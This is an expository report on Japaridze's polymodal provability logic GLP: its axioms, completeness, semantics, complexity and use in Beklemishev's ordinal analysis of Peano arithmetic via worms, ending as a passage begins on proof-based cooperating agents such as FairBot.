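# Japaridze's polymodal provability logic GLP and its uses

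## From Gödel–Löb logic to GLP

Japaridze's polymodal provability logic (GLP) is a propositional logic for reasoning about what mathematical theories can prove, including what they can prove about themselves. It adds infinitely many operators [0], [1], [2], ... to the usual connectives ("and", "not", "if ... then"). The formula [0]p means that p is provable in some fixed theory, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. The formula [1]p means that p is provable with some extra help, and [2]p means that p is provable with still more. Giorgi Japaridze introduced the logic in his 1986 doctoral thesis at Moscow State University.

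GLP extends an older system, Gödel–Löb logic (GL), which has a single operator □ for "provable". GL captures everything PA can prove, in propositional terms, about its own provability. It does the same for many other theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry counts this as a weakness as well as a strength, because GL cannot distinguish between theories that differ a good deal. Comparing theories therefore requires a more expressive logic. GLP's higher operators express graded claims that a theory's theorems are true, and logicians have used them to measure the strength of PA. AI research has mostly used GL, for programs that cooperate by proving things about each other and for systems that must trust their successors.

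### Provability inside arithmetic

Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be coded as numbers. Under a fixed coding, "x codes a PA proof of the formula with code y" is a relation between numbers that a computer can check, like "x divides y". Prefixing it with "there is an x such that" gives an arithmetical formula for provability. We write □A for the sentence that A is provable in PA, ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and ⊤ for a trivial truth. Then ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent, and ◇A, short for ¬□¬A, expresses that A is consistent with PA.

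Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 states that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. *Topological interpretations of provability logic* (Beklemishev and Gabelaia, 2018) states the theorem more generally, for any consistent theory whose axioms can be listed mechanically and which contains elementary arithmetic (EA), a theory far weaker than PA.

Gödel had worked with a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered with a more general theorem, that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. PA therefore proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it also proves A, which is surprising because the implication seems harmless for any sentence.

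The proof uses three facts about □, now known as Löb's conditions:

- if PA proves A, then PA proves □A;
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- PA proves □A → □□A.

Suppose PA proves □A → A. Gödel's diagonal construction gives a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → A). Reason inside PA and assume □B. Since B provably implies □B → A, we get □(□B → A), and so □□B → □A. The third condition gives □□B, so □A holds, and A follows from □A → A. Thus PA proves □B → A. This is provably equivalent to B, so PA proves B, then □B, and therefore A.

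Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ expresses the consistency of PA, so if PA proves it, PA proves a contradiction.

GL turns this into a logic. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, the distribution principle □(p → q) → (□p → □q), and Löb's axiom □(□p → p) → □p. Its rules are modus ponens and the step from p to □p. The principle □p → □□p is derivable in GL, but □p → p is not, and adding it would make the logic inconsistent. Löb's axiom first appeared in modal form in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logic of ethics, which did not involve arithmetic.

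In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is arithmetically complete. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained from it by replacing the variables with sentences and □ with the provability formula. The year before, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin had shown that self-reference can be eliminated in GL. If every p in a formula A(p) stands under a □, then p ↔ A(p) has a solution that doesn't contain p and is unique up to provable equivalence. For instance, a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The literature on agents that cooperate by proof relies heavily on this result.

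### Grading sentences by their quantifiers

Consistency is a weak guarantee because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. By Gödel's theorem, PA remains consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which asserts that PA proves a contradiction. A reflection principle gives a stronger guarantee, that whatever the theory proves is true. Alfred Tarski showed that no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. Truth can be defined for sentences up to any given level of complexity, however, so we state a separate reflection principle for each level.

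The complexity of a sentence is the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists", ignoring bounded quantifiers such as "for all x below 100", which a finite check can settle. A Π_n sentence begins with n alternating blocks of unbounded quantifiers, starting with "for all". A Σ_n sentence is the same but starts with "there exists". For example, "this program never crashes" is Π_1, since it is about every step of the run, and "this program eventually stops" is Σ_1. "This program stops on every input" is Π_2, since it means that for every input there is a step at which the program stops. Its negation, "on some input this program runs for ever", is Σ_2. The consistency of PA is Π_1, because it means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

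PA proves every true Σ_1 sentence. Each such sentence is equivalent to the claim that some program halts, and if the program does halt, the record of its run can be turned into a proof in PA. PA does not prove every true Π_1 sentence. For example, it does not prove its own consistency.

### The axioms of GLP

A sentence is n-provable if it follows from PA plus all true Π_n sentences. The formula [n]φ means that φ is n-provable. PA already proves every true Π_0 sentence, so [0] is ordinary provability. The formula ⟨n⟩φ abbreviates ¬[n]¬φ and means that φ is n-consistent, that is, consistent with PA plus all true Π_n sentences.

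The operators from [1] upwards are used to describe theories and do not express proof in the everyday sense. No program can list the true Π_1 sentences, so nobody can mechanically check whether an alleged 1-proof uses only genuine axioms.

In the economical form that Shamkanov (2025), in *(Non-)well-founded derivations in the provability logic GLP*, uses, the axioms are, for every n:

- all propositional tautologies;
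- the distribution principle for each operator, [n](p → q) → ([n]p → [n]q);
- Löb's axiom for each operator, [n]([n]p → p) → [n]p;
- a first linking axiom, which carries provability up a level, [n]p → [n+1]p;
- a second linking axiom, which makes consistency at one level provable at the next, ⟨n⟩p → [n+1]⟨n⟩p.

The rules are modus ponens and inferring [0]p from p. Many papers state the two linking axioms for any m < n instead of for n and n+1. The two versions are equivalent, because the general axioms can be derived one level at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also lists [m]p → [n][m]p for m ≤ n, which is redundant because [m]p implies [m][m]p, which implies [n][m]p.

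The first three lines restate GL for each operator. They hold in arithmetic because Löb's three conditions hold for [n] as well as for □. Only the last condition, that [n]φ implies [n][n]φ, needs an argument. The formula [n]φ means "there is a true Π_n sentence π, and a PA proof of π → φ", which is a Σ_(n+1) sentence. Every true Σ_(n+1) sentence is n-provable, because it follows from a true Π_n instance. So if φ is n-provable, this fact is n-provable too. The argument can be formalized in PA.

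The linking axiom [n]p → [n+1]p holds because every Π_n sentence is also Π_(n+1), with an idle quantifier added, so every extra axiom available at level n is also available at level n+1. The second linking axiom, ⟨n⟩p → [n+1]⟨n⟩p, holds because ⟨n⟩p is the negation of a Σ_(n+1) sentence and is therefore Π_(n+1). If it is true, it is one of the extra axioms at level n+1, so it has a one-line proof there.

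Consistency thus behaves very differently at neighbouring levels. If PA is consistent, [0] does not reach that fact, while [1] reaches it at once: ⟨0⟩⊤ → [1]⟨0⟩⊤ is an instance of the last axiom. But [1] has no grip on its own consistency. Take Löb's axiom for [n] and put ⊥ for p. The formula [n]⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ⟨n⟩⊤, so the axiom becomes [n]⟨n⟩⊤ → [n]⊥, and turning it round gives

⟨n⟩⊤ → ¬[n]⟨n⟩⊤.

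Gödel's theorem returns at every level, however many true axioms one has thrown in on the way up.

The linking axioms also make a single step up worth more than any number of steps along. Suppose ⟨1⟩⊤. Then ⟨0⟩⊤, by the first linking axiom, and so [1]⟨0⟩⊤, by the second. Whatever is 1-provable is compatible with whatever is 1-consistent, which gives ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⊤ and from there ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤: PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" joins its axioms. Feed this back in and the result is ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤, and so on for as long as one likes. One assertion of 1-consistency therefore implies every finite iteration of plain consistency. (Such strings of diamonds ending in ⊤ are the "worms" of Beklemishev's work on PA.)

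### What n-consistency amounts to

A theory is n-consistent exactly when every Σ_n sentence it proves is true. If the theory proves a false Σ_n sentence, the negation of that sentence is a true Π_n sentence that is inconsistent with the theory. Conversely, if some true Π_n sentence is inconsistent with the theory, then the theory proves its negation, which is a false Σ_n sentence.

If all provable Σ_n sentences are true, then so are all provable Π_(n+1) sentences. Suppose the theory proves a false sentence "for all x, σ(x)", where σ is Σ_n. Then σ(k) is false for some number k, but the theory proves σ(k), so it proves a false Σ_n sentence. The converse holds because every Σ_n sentence counts as Π_(n+1). The statements ⟨n⟩⊤, "all provable Σ_n sentences are true" and "all provable Π_(n+1) sentences are true" are therefore equivalent, and the operators of GLP are a compact notation for reflection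 principles. At level 0, this means that consistency alone guarantees the truth of every Π_1 theorem.

A theory can be 0-consistent without being 1-consistent. If PA is consistent, one example is PA plus the Σ_1 sentence "there is a PA proof of a contradiction". This theory is 0-consistent, but it is not 1-consistent because it proves that sentence, which is false.

### Japaridze's reading, and completeness

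Japaridze himself had a different interpretation, based on the ω-rule. This infinitary rule of inference allows one to conclude "for all x, φ(x)" from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. On his reading, [1]φ means that φ is provable with the ω-rule, [2]φ that it is provable with two nested uses of the rule, and so on. *The omega-rule interpretation of transfinite provability logic* (Fernández Duque and Joosten, 2018) explains that the nesting matters and the number of uses does not, because several applications side by side can be combined into one. Extra strength comes only when each of the infinitely many premises of one application needs an application of its own.

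The two readings give [n] different strengths. If a program stops on every input, then for each input k, PA can prove that it stops on k, by following the run, and one use of the ω-rule gives the general statement. Every true Π_2 sentence is therefore provable in the sense of Japaridze's [1]. On the other reading, [1] adds only the true Π_1 sentences to PA, and a true Π_2 sentence may not be provable until [2]. GLP is correct for both readings. Beklemishev and Gabelaia point out that the proof-theoretic applications need the reading in terms of true Π_n sentences, and the rest of this report uses it.

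Logicians already knew, by a fairly direct extension of Solovay's theorem, that the logic of each operator on its own is exactly GL. Japaridze found the joint logic of all the operators. His completeness theorem states that GLP proves a formula exactly when PA proves all of its arithmetical translations. The two linking axioms are therefore the only general laws connecting the grades of provability that need to be added to GL for each operator. In its current form, the theorem covers any theory T that contains PA and, for every n, is consistent with the statement "T is n-consistent". Konstantin Ignatiev later simplified Japaridze's work and extended it to a wider class of provability predicates, and George Boolos included the two-operator case in his textbook on the subject.

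### Why GLP has no frames

Modal logicians normally study a logic through Kripke frames. A frame is a set of points with a relation R_n for each operator [n], and [n]p is true at x when p is true at every point that R_n relates x to. The finite trees are frames for GL that make formulas easy to test, and Solovay's proof works by simulating such trees inside arithmetic. A short argument shows that GLP has no adequate frames.

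Löb's axiom forbids infinite forward chains, so no point is R_0-related to itself. The axiom [0]p → [1]p requires that x R_0 y whenever x R_1 y. (Otherwise the axiom fails at x when p is true everywhere except at y.) The axiom ⟨0⟩p → [1]⟨0⟩p requires that y R_0 z whenever x R_1 y and x R_0 z. (Otherwise it fails at x when p is true only at z.) Suppose x R_1 y. Then x R_0 y by the first requirement, and the second, with y in place of z, gives y R_0 y. Löb's axiom rules this out, so R_1 is empty.

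The same argument shows that every relation except R_0 is empty, so [1]⊥ holds at every point of every GLP frame, although GLP does not prove it. Beklemishev and Wang (2024), in *Periodic frames*, describe this as a very strong failure of completeness. In arithmetic, [1]⊥ would mean that PA refutes some true Π_1 sentence.

### What people use instead

Beklemishev's *Kripke semantics for provability logic GLP* isolates a slightly weaker logic, J, which does have good frames. J omits [m]p → [n]p but keeps two of its consequences, [m]p → [n][m]p and [m]p → [m][n]p. A finite frame for J looks like an ordering whose points are themselves orderings. R_0 runs between the large points, R_1 runs inside them, and so on down. A step along R_1 is no longer a step along R_0, so the argument that rules out such frames for GLP does not apply to J. Limits of growing J-models then provide models, though not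 frames, for GLP. Beklemishev (2011) also used J in *A simplified proof of arithmetical completeness theorem for provability logic GLP* to bring the proof of Japaridze's theorem much closer to Solovay's original construction.

Another approach replaces frames with topology. Formulas stand for subsets of a space, and ⟨n⟩p stands for the set of limit points of p, which are the points that have other members of p in every neighbourhood. Harold Simmons and Leo Esakia found in the 1970s that Löb's axiom then holds exactly when the space is scattered, meaning that every non-empty subset has an isolated point. A GLP-space has a series of scattered topologies on the same points. Each topology contains the previous one, which yields the first linking axiom. Every set of limit points in one topology is also open in the next, which yields the second.

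Beklemishev and Gabelaia proved in *Topological completeness of the provability logic GLP* (2018) that GLP is complete for these spaces. The proof needs only standard set theory, but it relies heavily on the axiom of choice, and the resulting spaces are not natural. The natural candidates are the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, with topologies generated step by step from their usual order. The third of these topologies has limit points only if a certain large cardinal exists, which standard set theory cannot prove. If no such cardinal exists, [2]⊥ holds everywhere on these spaces, and the problem with frames recurs one level higher. It is still unknown whether GLP is complete for the ordinals with these topologies. Beklemishev and Wang avoided these difficulties by letting formulas stand only for "periodic" sets of ordinals, in which case an explicit model on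 the ordinal ε0 suffices.

Work since then has dealt with infinite sets of formulas, where a consistent set may lack a model in a given class even though each of its finite subsets has one. Shamkanov proved that every set consistent with GLP holds at some point of a GLP-space. Aguilera and Stepanov (2026), in *Strong Completeness of the Logic J*, showed that the spaces built for the earlier completeness theorem are not enough. Their counterexample consists of every finite iteration of plain consistency, ⟨0⟩⊤, ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤ and so on, together with [1]⊥ and [0][1]⊥. No point of those spaces satisfies all these formulas. The example also shows that, although 1-consistency implies every iteration of consistency, all the iterations together do not imply 1-consistency. They also proved that every set consistent with J has a model once some topological structure is added to J's trees, and a version of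 this result carries over to GLP. Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda (2025), in *Provability Models*, instead attached a theory to each point of a Kripke model, so that a boxed formula is true at a point when the theories at accessible points prove it. Conditions that no frame could meet then become rules of inference in those theories, and GLP is complete for the resulting models.

The argument against frames may matter little for the uses of GLP. Pakhomov (2013) remarks in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that the applications in proof theory mainly use formulas without variables. Ignatiev had already found a single universal Kripke model for these formulas in 1993. The argument against frames depends on making a variable p true at one chosen point and nowhere else, which is impossible when the formulas have no variables.

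### How hard it is to decide

GL is decidable, and testing whether it proves a given formula is PSPACE-complete. The test needs memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length, and it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable within such a limit. *PSPACE-decidability of Japaridze's polymodal logic* (Shapirovsky, 2008) shows that polynomial memory is also enough for GLP. The method translates each formula into J and searches J's nested orderings for a counterexample, keeping only a small part of the ordering in memory at any time. Since GLP contains GL, it is also PSPACE-complete, even though it has infinitely many operators.

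The formulas without variables are a different story. For GL they are easy, with a polynomial-time test. For GLP, Pakhomov proved that they are already PSPACE-complete. He encoded true-or-false puzzles with alternating quantifiers, the standard hard problem for PSPACE, and let variable-free formulas such as ⟨1⟩⟨6⟩⊤ play the part of the puzzle's variables. Longer puzzles need more operators, and this is essential to the method, because he also proved that for any fixed number of operators the variable-free formulas have a polynomial-time test. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with a polynomial-time test for the whole variable-free fragment, which is a misreading.)

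## Measuring the strength of Peano arithmetic

An ordinal analysis measures a theory by how much transfinite induction it takes to prove the theory consistent. Transfinite induction extends ordinary induction from the natural numbers to a longer order. If a property holds at a position whenever it holds at all earlier positions, then it holds everywhere. The ordinals name the positions. After 0, 1, 2, ... come ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on up to ω·2, and later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε0 is the first one beyond all such towers of ω's. Every ordinal below ε0 has a finite name written with 0, ω, addition and exponentiation, so formulas of arithmetic can refer to these ordinals through codes.

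Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent. He used transfinite induction up to ε0 for simple formulas, and otherwise only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Joosten (2012) notes in *Π⁰₁-ordinal analysis beyond first-order arithmetic* that various philosophers and logicians regard PRA as a good candidate for finitism, the part of mathematics that makes no strong assumptions about infinite objects. PA proves induction along each ordinal below ε0, but it cannot prove the induction that Gentzen used, since it would then prove its own consistency. For this reason ε0 counts as the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA.

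Gentzen assigned ordinals to proofs, whereas Beklemishev (2001), in *Provability algebras and proof-theoretic ordinals, I*, recovered the ordinals from the provability operators. His base theory is elementary arithmetic (EA), which has axioms for addition, multiplication and exponentiation and allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. In this section, the operators therefore express provability over EA instead of PA.

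### PA as a ladder of reflection principles

The first step is a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that PA is equivalent to EA plus ⟨n⟩⊤ for every n. Since ⟨n⟩⊤ is equivalent to the statement that every Σ_n sentence provable in EA is true, adding PA's induction axioms to EA gives the same theory as adding reflection over EA.

Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2019), in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth*, show how induction follows from reflection. For any formula φ(x) and each number k, EA proves "if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) implies φ(x+1) for every x up to k, then φ(k) holds" by chaining k implications. EA also proves that such a proof exists for every k. By reflection, the quoted statement is then true for every k, which is induction for φ.

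In the other direction, PA can rewrite any EA proof of a Σ_n sentence so that every formula in it stays below a fixed complexity. PA has a truth definition for formulas of that complexity, so it can prove by induction on the length of the proof that every line is true.

The correspondence also holds level by level. Let IΣ_n be EA with induction for Σ_n formulas. Daniel Leivant showed that for n ≥ 1, IΣ_n is equivalent to EA plus ⟨n+1⟩⊤. One level lower, EA plus ⟨1⟩⊤ is EA+, which adds to EA the axiom that superexponentiation (iterated exponentiation, such as 2^(2^(2^2))) is defined for every input.

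A proof of a contradiction in PA would use only finitely many of the statements ⟨n⟩⊤, and the one with the largest n implies the others. PA is therefore consistent if each ⟨n⟩⊤ is consistent with EA, that is, if ⟨0⟩⟨n⟩⊤ holds for all n. PA proves each instance of this, because ⟨n+1⟩⊤ implies ⟨0⟩⟨n⟩⊤. It does not prove the general statement, which is proved by transfinite induction instead.

### Worms and their ordinals

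A worm is a formula ⟨n1⟩⟨n2⟩...⟨nk⟩⊤, written as the string n1n2...nk. The empty worm is ⊤. A worm A is below a worm B when GLP proves B → ⟨0⟩A, so that B implies the consistency of A. Thus 0 is below 00, which is below 000, and every finite string of 0s is below 1, because 1-consistency implies every finite iteration of consistency. Different strings can be equivalent, as with 10 and 1, which GLP proves imply each other. If equivalent worms are treated as one, the order is a well-order of type ε0.

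*A finitary treatment of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (Beklemishev, Joosten and Vervoort, 2005) gives the translation into ordinals. A string of k zeros has ordinal k. In any other worm, the zeros divide the string into blocks, some of which may be empty. Lowering every letter in a block by one gives a new string, and the block contributes ω raised to that string's ordinal. The worm's ordinal is the sum of these powers, starting with the last block. For 101, the blocks are 1 and 1. Lowering turns each into 0, whose ordinal is 1, so the sum is ω^1 + ω^1 = ω·2.

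| Worm | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| 0^k (k zeros) | k |
| 1 | ω |
| 01 | ω+1 |
| 101 | ω·2 |
| 11 | ω² |
| 2 | ω^ω |
| 1012 | ω^(ω+1) + ω |
| 3 | ω^(ω^ω) |

The single-letter worms 1, 2, 3, ... climb the tower whose limit is ε0, and these are exactly the statements that build up PA.

The worm order makes sense only if no worm lies below itself. If GLP proved A → ⟨0⟩A, then Löb's axiom would give ¬A, so one has to know that GLP refutes no worm. PA cannot formalize the early proofs of this, because they relied on the soundness of arithmetic or on induction up to ε0. It was therefore unclear whether PA could prove that the worm order and the usual notation for ε0 are the same, and so whether Beklemishev's theorem was really Gentzen's. Beklemishev and colleagues later proved the two orders isomorphic within EA.

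### The reduction property

The finite iterations of consistency, ⟨0⟩⊤, ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤, ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤ and so on, are together weaker than 1-consistency, ⟨1⟩⊤. But by the reduction property, EA plus all of these iterations proves the same Π_1 sentences as EA plus ⟨1⟩⊤.

For the general version, fix n and φ and define

Q_0 = ⟨n⟩φ, Q_(k+1) = ⟨n⟩(φ ∧ Q_k).

GLP proves that ⟨n+1⟩φ implies every Q_k. By the reduction property, EA + ⟨n+1⟩φ and EA + {Q_0, Q_1, Q_2, ...} prove the same Π_(n+1) sentences, so the infinite sequence of weaker statements can replace ⟨n+1⟩φ in proofs of sentences of that complexity.

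Beklemishev's *Calibrating Provability Logic* states the exact conditions for two theories, S and V. The axioms of S must have complexity at most Π_(n+2), and V must prove all of S. Then adding to S the level-(n+1) reflection principle for V yields the same Π_(n+1) theorems as adding all finite iterations of level-n reflection for V. EA's axioms are at most Π_2, so S can be EA for every n, and taking V to be EA + φ gives the version above.

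Pona and Joosten (2019), in *The Reduction Property Revisited*, describe an equivalent form that replaces a reflection axiom with a rule. The rule lets one infer from a proved Π_(n+1) sentence that the sentence is n-consistent with a given theory. They point out that the case n = 1 over EA is Charles Parsons's classical theorem that IΣ_1 proves no Π_2 sentences beyond those of PRA.

The proof of the reduction property uses cut elimination, which removes auxiliary lemmas from a proof but can lengthen it superexponentially. EA+ proves that numbers this large exist, so the argument can be carried out in EA+.

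### The consistency proof

We can now prove in EA+, with transfinite induction along the worms, that every worm is consistent with EA. Suppose that ⟨0⟩B holds for every worm B below A. There are three cases.

- A is the empty worm. EA+ proves that EA is consistent.
- A is 0B. Since B is below A, ⟨0⟩B holds by assumption. If EA refuted 0B, it would prove the Σ_1 sentence [0]¬B. EA+ proves that all Σ_1 theorems of EA are true, so [0]¬B would be true, contradicting ⟨0⟩B.
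- A is (n+1)B. Take φ to be B in the reduction property. Each Q_k is below A, so each is consistent with EA. If A were inconsistent with EA, then EA + A would prove 0 = 1. By the reduction property, EA plus the Q_k would prove it too. That proof would use only finitely many of them, and the last of these implies the rest, so a single Q_k would be inconsistent with EA.

By induction, every worm is consistent with EA. In particular, the worms 1, 2, 3, ... are consistent with EA, so PA is consistent. The induction is on the statement "the worm A is consistent with EA", which is Π_1, so the proof assumes only EA+ and transfinite induction up to ε0 for Π_1 formulas.

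### What the proof is worth

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any proof that PA is consistent must assume something that goes beyond PA. Here that assumption must be the induction up to ε0, because EA+ is a small part of PA. The proof therefore gives no new reason to believe that PA is consistent to anyone who finds that induction more doubtful than PA.

Still, the assumption is more than a restatement of PA's consistency. PA allows induction for formulas with any number of alternating quantifiers, while the proof needs it only for Π_1 formulas, along an order that one can picture fairly concretely. Someone who doubts reasoning with many nested quantifiers, but can see why there is no infinite descent below ε0, therefore gets a reason to believe that PA is consistent. I expect few people are in that position, since most who accept that ε0 is well-founded already accept PA.

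PA's ordinal also depends on the notation chosen. Suppose we order the numbers in the usual way, but switch to an endlessly descending order from the first number that codes a PA proof of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, this is just the usual order, of type ω. Yet induction along it proves PA consistent, because a contradiction would leave the numbers from that point onwards with no least element, which induction rules out. By this measure PA's ordinal would be ω. Joosten concedes that pathological notations can make PA's ordinal much smaller or larger, and relies on judgement to recognize a natural one. The order on worms at least has a justification, since it is the order of provable consistency.

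The method works better as a way to measure a theory's strength. It starts from EA and repeatedly adds a statement that the theory built so far is consistent, taking unions at limit stages. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939. It takes ε0 stages to obtain all the Π_1 theorems of PA, and ε0·2 stages for those of PA plus "PA is consistent". Two older ways of assigning ordinals give ε0 for both theories.

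One can also count iterations of reflection at each higher level, which gives every theory a sequence of ordinals. Beklemishev (2023), in *Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra*, lists (ω^ω, ω, 1, 0, 0, ...) for IΣ_1 and (ε0, ε0, ε0, ...) for PA. The first three entries for IΣ_1 are the ordinals of the worms 2, 1 and 0. Adding to PA the Paris–Harrington principle, a true combinatorial statement that PA cannot prove, gives (ε0², ε0·2, ε0, ε0, ...), which differs from the sequence for PA only in the first two entries. The sequences whose entries all lie below ε0 are exactly the points of Ignatiev's universal model for the variable-free formulas of GLP.

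### The worm battle

The reduction property also yields a game about strings of numbers, called worms. It resembles the Hydra game of Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris, in which Hercules cuts off heads that grow back. *Arithmetical and Hyperarithmetical Worm Battles* (Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues, 2021) gives the rules used here. What happens at step k depends on the first letter of the worm.

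- If it is 0, delete it.
- If it is m > 0, take the longest initial stretch in which every letter is at least m. Lower its first letter by one, and put k+1 copies of the changed stretch in place of the original. The rest of the worm stays as it was.

The worm dies when no letters remain. The worm 1 becomes 00 at step 1, then 0, and dies at step 3. The worm 11 lasts until step 19:

| Step | Worm | Ordinal |
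|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | ω² |
| 1 | 0101 | ω·2+1 |
| 2 | 101 | ω·2 |
| 3 | 000001 | ω+5 |
| 8 | 1 | ω |
| 9 | 0000000000 | 10 |
| 19 | empty | 0 |

The worm 2 becomes 11 at step 1, 010101 at step 2 and 10101 at step 3. It is 101 at step 10 and 1 at step 24. At step 25 it becomes 26 zeros, and it dies at step 51. The worm 111 dies at step 65·2^127 − 5, about 10^40.

Every worm dies because each step lowers its ordinal, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. When the worm is (n+1)B, step k replaces it with a string equivalent to Q_k from the reduction property, which has a smaller ordinal. Deleting a zero also lowers the ordinal.

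For any particular worm, PA proves that it dies, since this is a true Σ_1 sentence. The general statement "every worm dies" is Π_2, and PA does not prove it. Beklemishev showed that it is equivalent, over PRA, to the 1-consistency of PA, which says that all of PA's Σ_1 theorems are true. 1-consistency implies that every worm dies because a weak theory can show that, for each worm, PA proves that it dies. The converse uses the fact that the lifetimes of worms outgrow every computable function that PA can prove total.

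Whether PA can prove that every worm dies depends on how fast the worms grow back. In his short note *The Worm Principle*, Beklemishev suggested a threshold of c·log(k) copies at step k, for some constant c. Weiermann gave the exact threshold, which is far lower, in a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. In his result, the number of copies at step k comes from applying the logarithm to k repeatedly, with the number of repetitions growing extremely slowly with k. If the repetitions grow as slowly as the inverse of a certain function attached to ε0, PA cannot prove that every worm dies. If they grow like the inverse of the corresponding function for any smaller ordinal, PA can prove it.

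Restricting the letters allowed in worms gives versions of the principle for weaker theories. Papafilippou (2020), in *Independent Combinatoric Worm Principles for First Order Arithmetic and Beyond*, tried to match these versions with the fragments of PA but could not prove an equivalence. A year later Fernández-Duque and colleagues, including Papafilippou, proved that the statement that every worm with letters from 0 to n dies is equivalent over EA to the 1-consistency of IΣ_n. They also allowed infinite ordinals as letters and showed that, with all letters below ω², the principle is equivalent to the 1-consistency of ACA, a theory that extends PA with sets of numbers defined by arithmetical formulas and with induction for all formulas about such sets.

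### A smaller calculus

The consistency proof never uses most of GLP's language. Its formulas need only ⊤, conjunction and the diamonds ⟨n⟩. Beklemishev's reflection calculus (RC) keeps just these, along with variables, and derives statements A ⊢ B, "A implies B". Apart from the usual rules for conjunction and implication, its principles are:

- if A ⊢ B, then ⟨n⟩A ⊢ ⟨n⟩B;
- ⟨n⟩⟨n⟩A ⊢ ⟨n⟩A;
- ⟨n⟩A ⊢ ⟨m⟩A, for n > m;
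- ⟨n⟩A ∧ ⟨m⟩B ⊢ ⟨n⟩(A ∧ ⟨m⟩B), for n > m.

RC has no axiom like Löb's. Evgeny Dashkov showed that, for formulas of this kind, RC proves A ⊢ B exactly when GLP proves A → B. He also showed that RC has finite models and a polynomial-time decision procedure, whereas GLP has no adequate frames and is PSPACE-complete. *Modular proof analysis and cut elimination for the Reflection Calculi* (Perini Brogi and Joosten, 2026) gives a purely syntactic proof of the correspondence for one operator, where GL takes the place of GLP.

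A diamond in RC can also stand for an operation on whole theories, including those with infinitely many axioms. This matters for the step beyond PA, because no single sentence can express reflection for all arithmetical formulas at once.

### Beyond Peano arithmetic

GLP extends easily to operators [α] for infinite ordinals α, with the same axioms. Finding a meaning for [ω] is harder because the finite operators already cover all the levels of arithmetical complexity, so [ω] needs a richer language. In 2012 Joosten reported several candidate readings that satisfied the axioms, but nobody had found a suitable reduction property for any of them.

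Beklemishev and Pakhomov solved the problem by adding truth predicates. The first applies to sentences of arithmetic, the second to sentences that may contain the first, and so on through the ordinals. The only axioms for these predicates are equivalences between "φ is true" and φ, one for each formula φ. These axioms add no new theorems in the old language, and all the extra strength comes from reflection.

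Two conservation theorems then replace the reduction property. The first resembles it, reducing reflection at one level of the richer language to iterated reflection at the level below. The second covers the addition of a new truth predicate, showing that the lowest level of reflection in the richer language proves the same sentences of the old language as full reflection in the old language does. The method now applies to theories of strength below Γ0, the ordinal that Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte identified as the limit of predicative mathematics, where the definition of a set may refer only to what is already available.

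*A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (Pakhomov and Lazar, October 2026) took the method past that limit. It analysed bar induction, a theory of numbers and sets that allows transfinite induction for every formula along any well-order. The calculus has two families of diamonds. One expresses that what a theory proves is true, and the other that what holds in all its ω-models is true. An ω-model has the ordinary natural numbers but possibly only some of the sets. The formulas denote fragments of bar induction, including several standard theories, and these fragments form a well-order whose length is the Bachmann–Howard ordinal, far above Γ0.

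Theories in general can be incomparable in consistency strength, and there are infinite descending chains of ever weaker ones. It is an old puzzle why the theories that mathematicians actually use nevertheless seem to be well-ordered by consistency strength. Pakhomov and Lazar prove that the theories named by their formulas are well-ordered in this way. Whether this explains the pattern depends on how many of the natural theories in that range have such a name, which they leave open.

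In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used the proof-checking language Lean to verify some of the subject's foundations, namely both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Solovay's completeness theorem for GL. They know of no earlier mechanization of Solovay's theorem, and of none that carried out the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. Proving the second incompleteness theorem directly would mean writing proofs in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. They avoided much of this by showing that the relevant sentences hold in every model of the theory and are therefore provable. Japaridze's completeness theorem and Beklemishev's consistency proof are not among their main results.

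## Agents that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both players defect in a single round.

The prediction can fail when the players are computer programs that receive each other's source code before choosing. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would then defect. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses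 GL to design agents whose cooperation does not depend on how the opponent's code is written.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

We write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". Formally, an agent is an arithmetical formula with one free variable, which stands for the opponent's code number. FairBot (FB) cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

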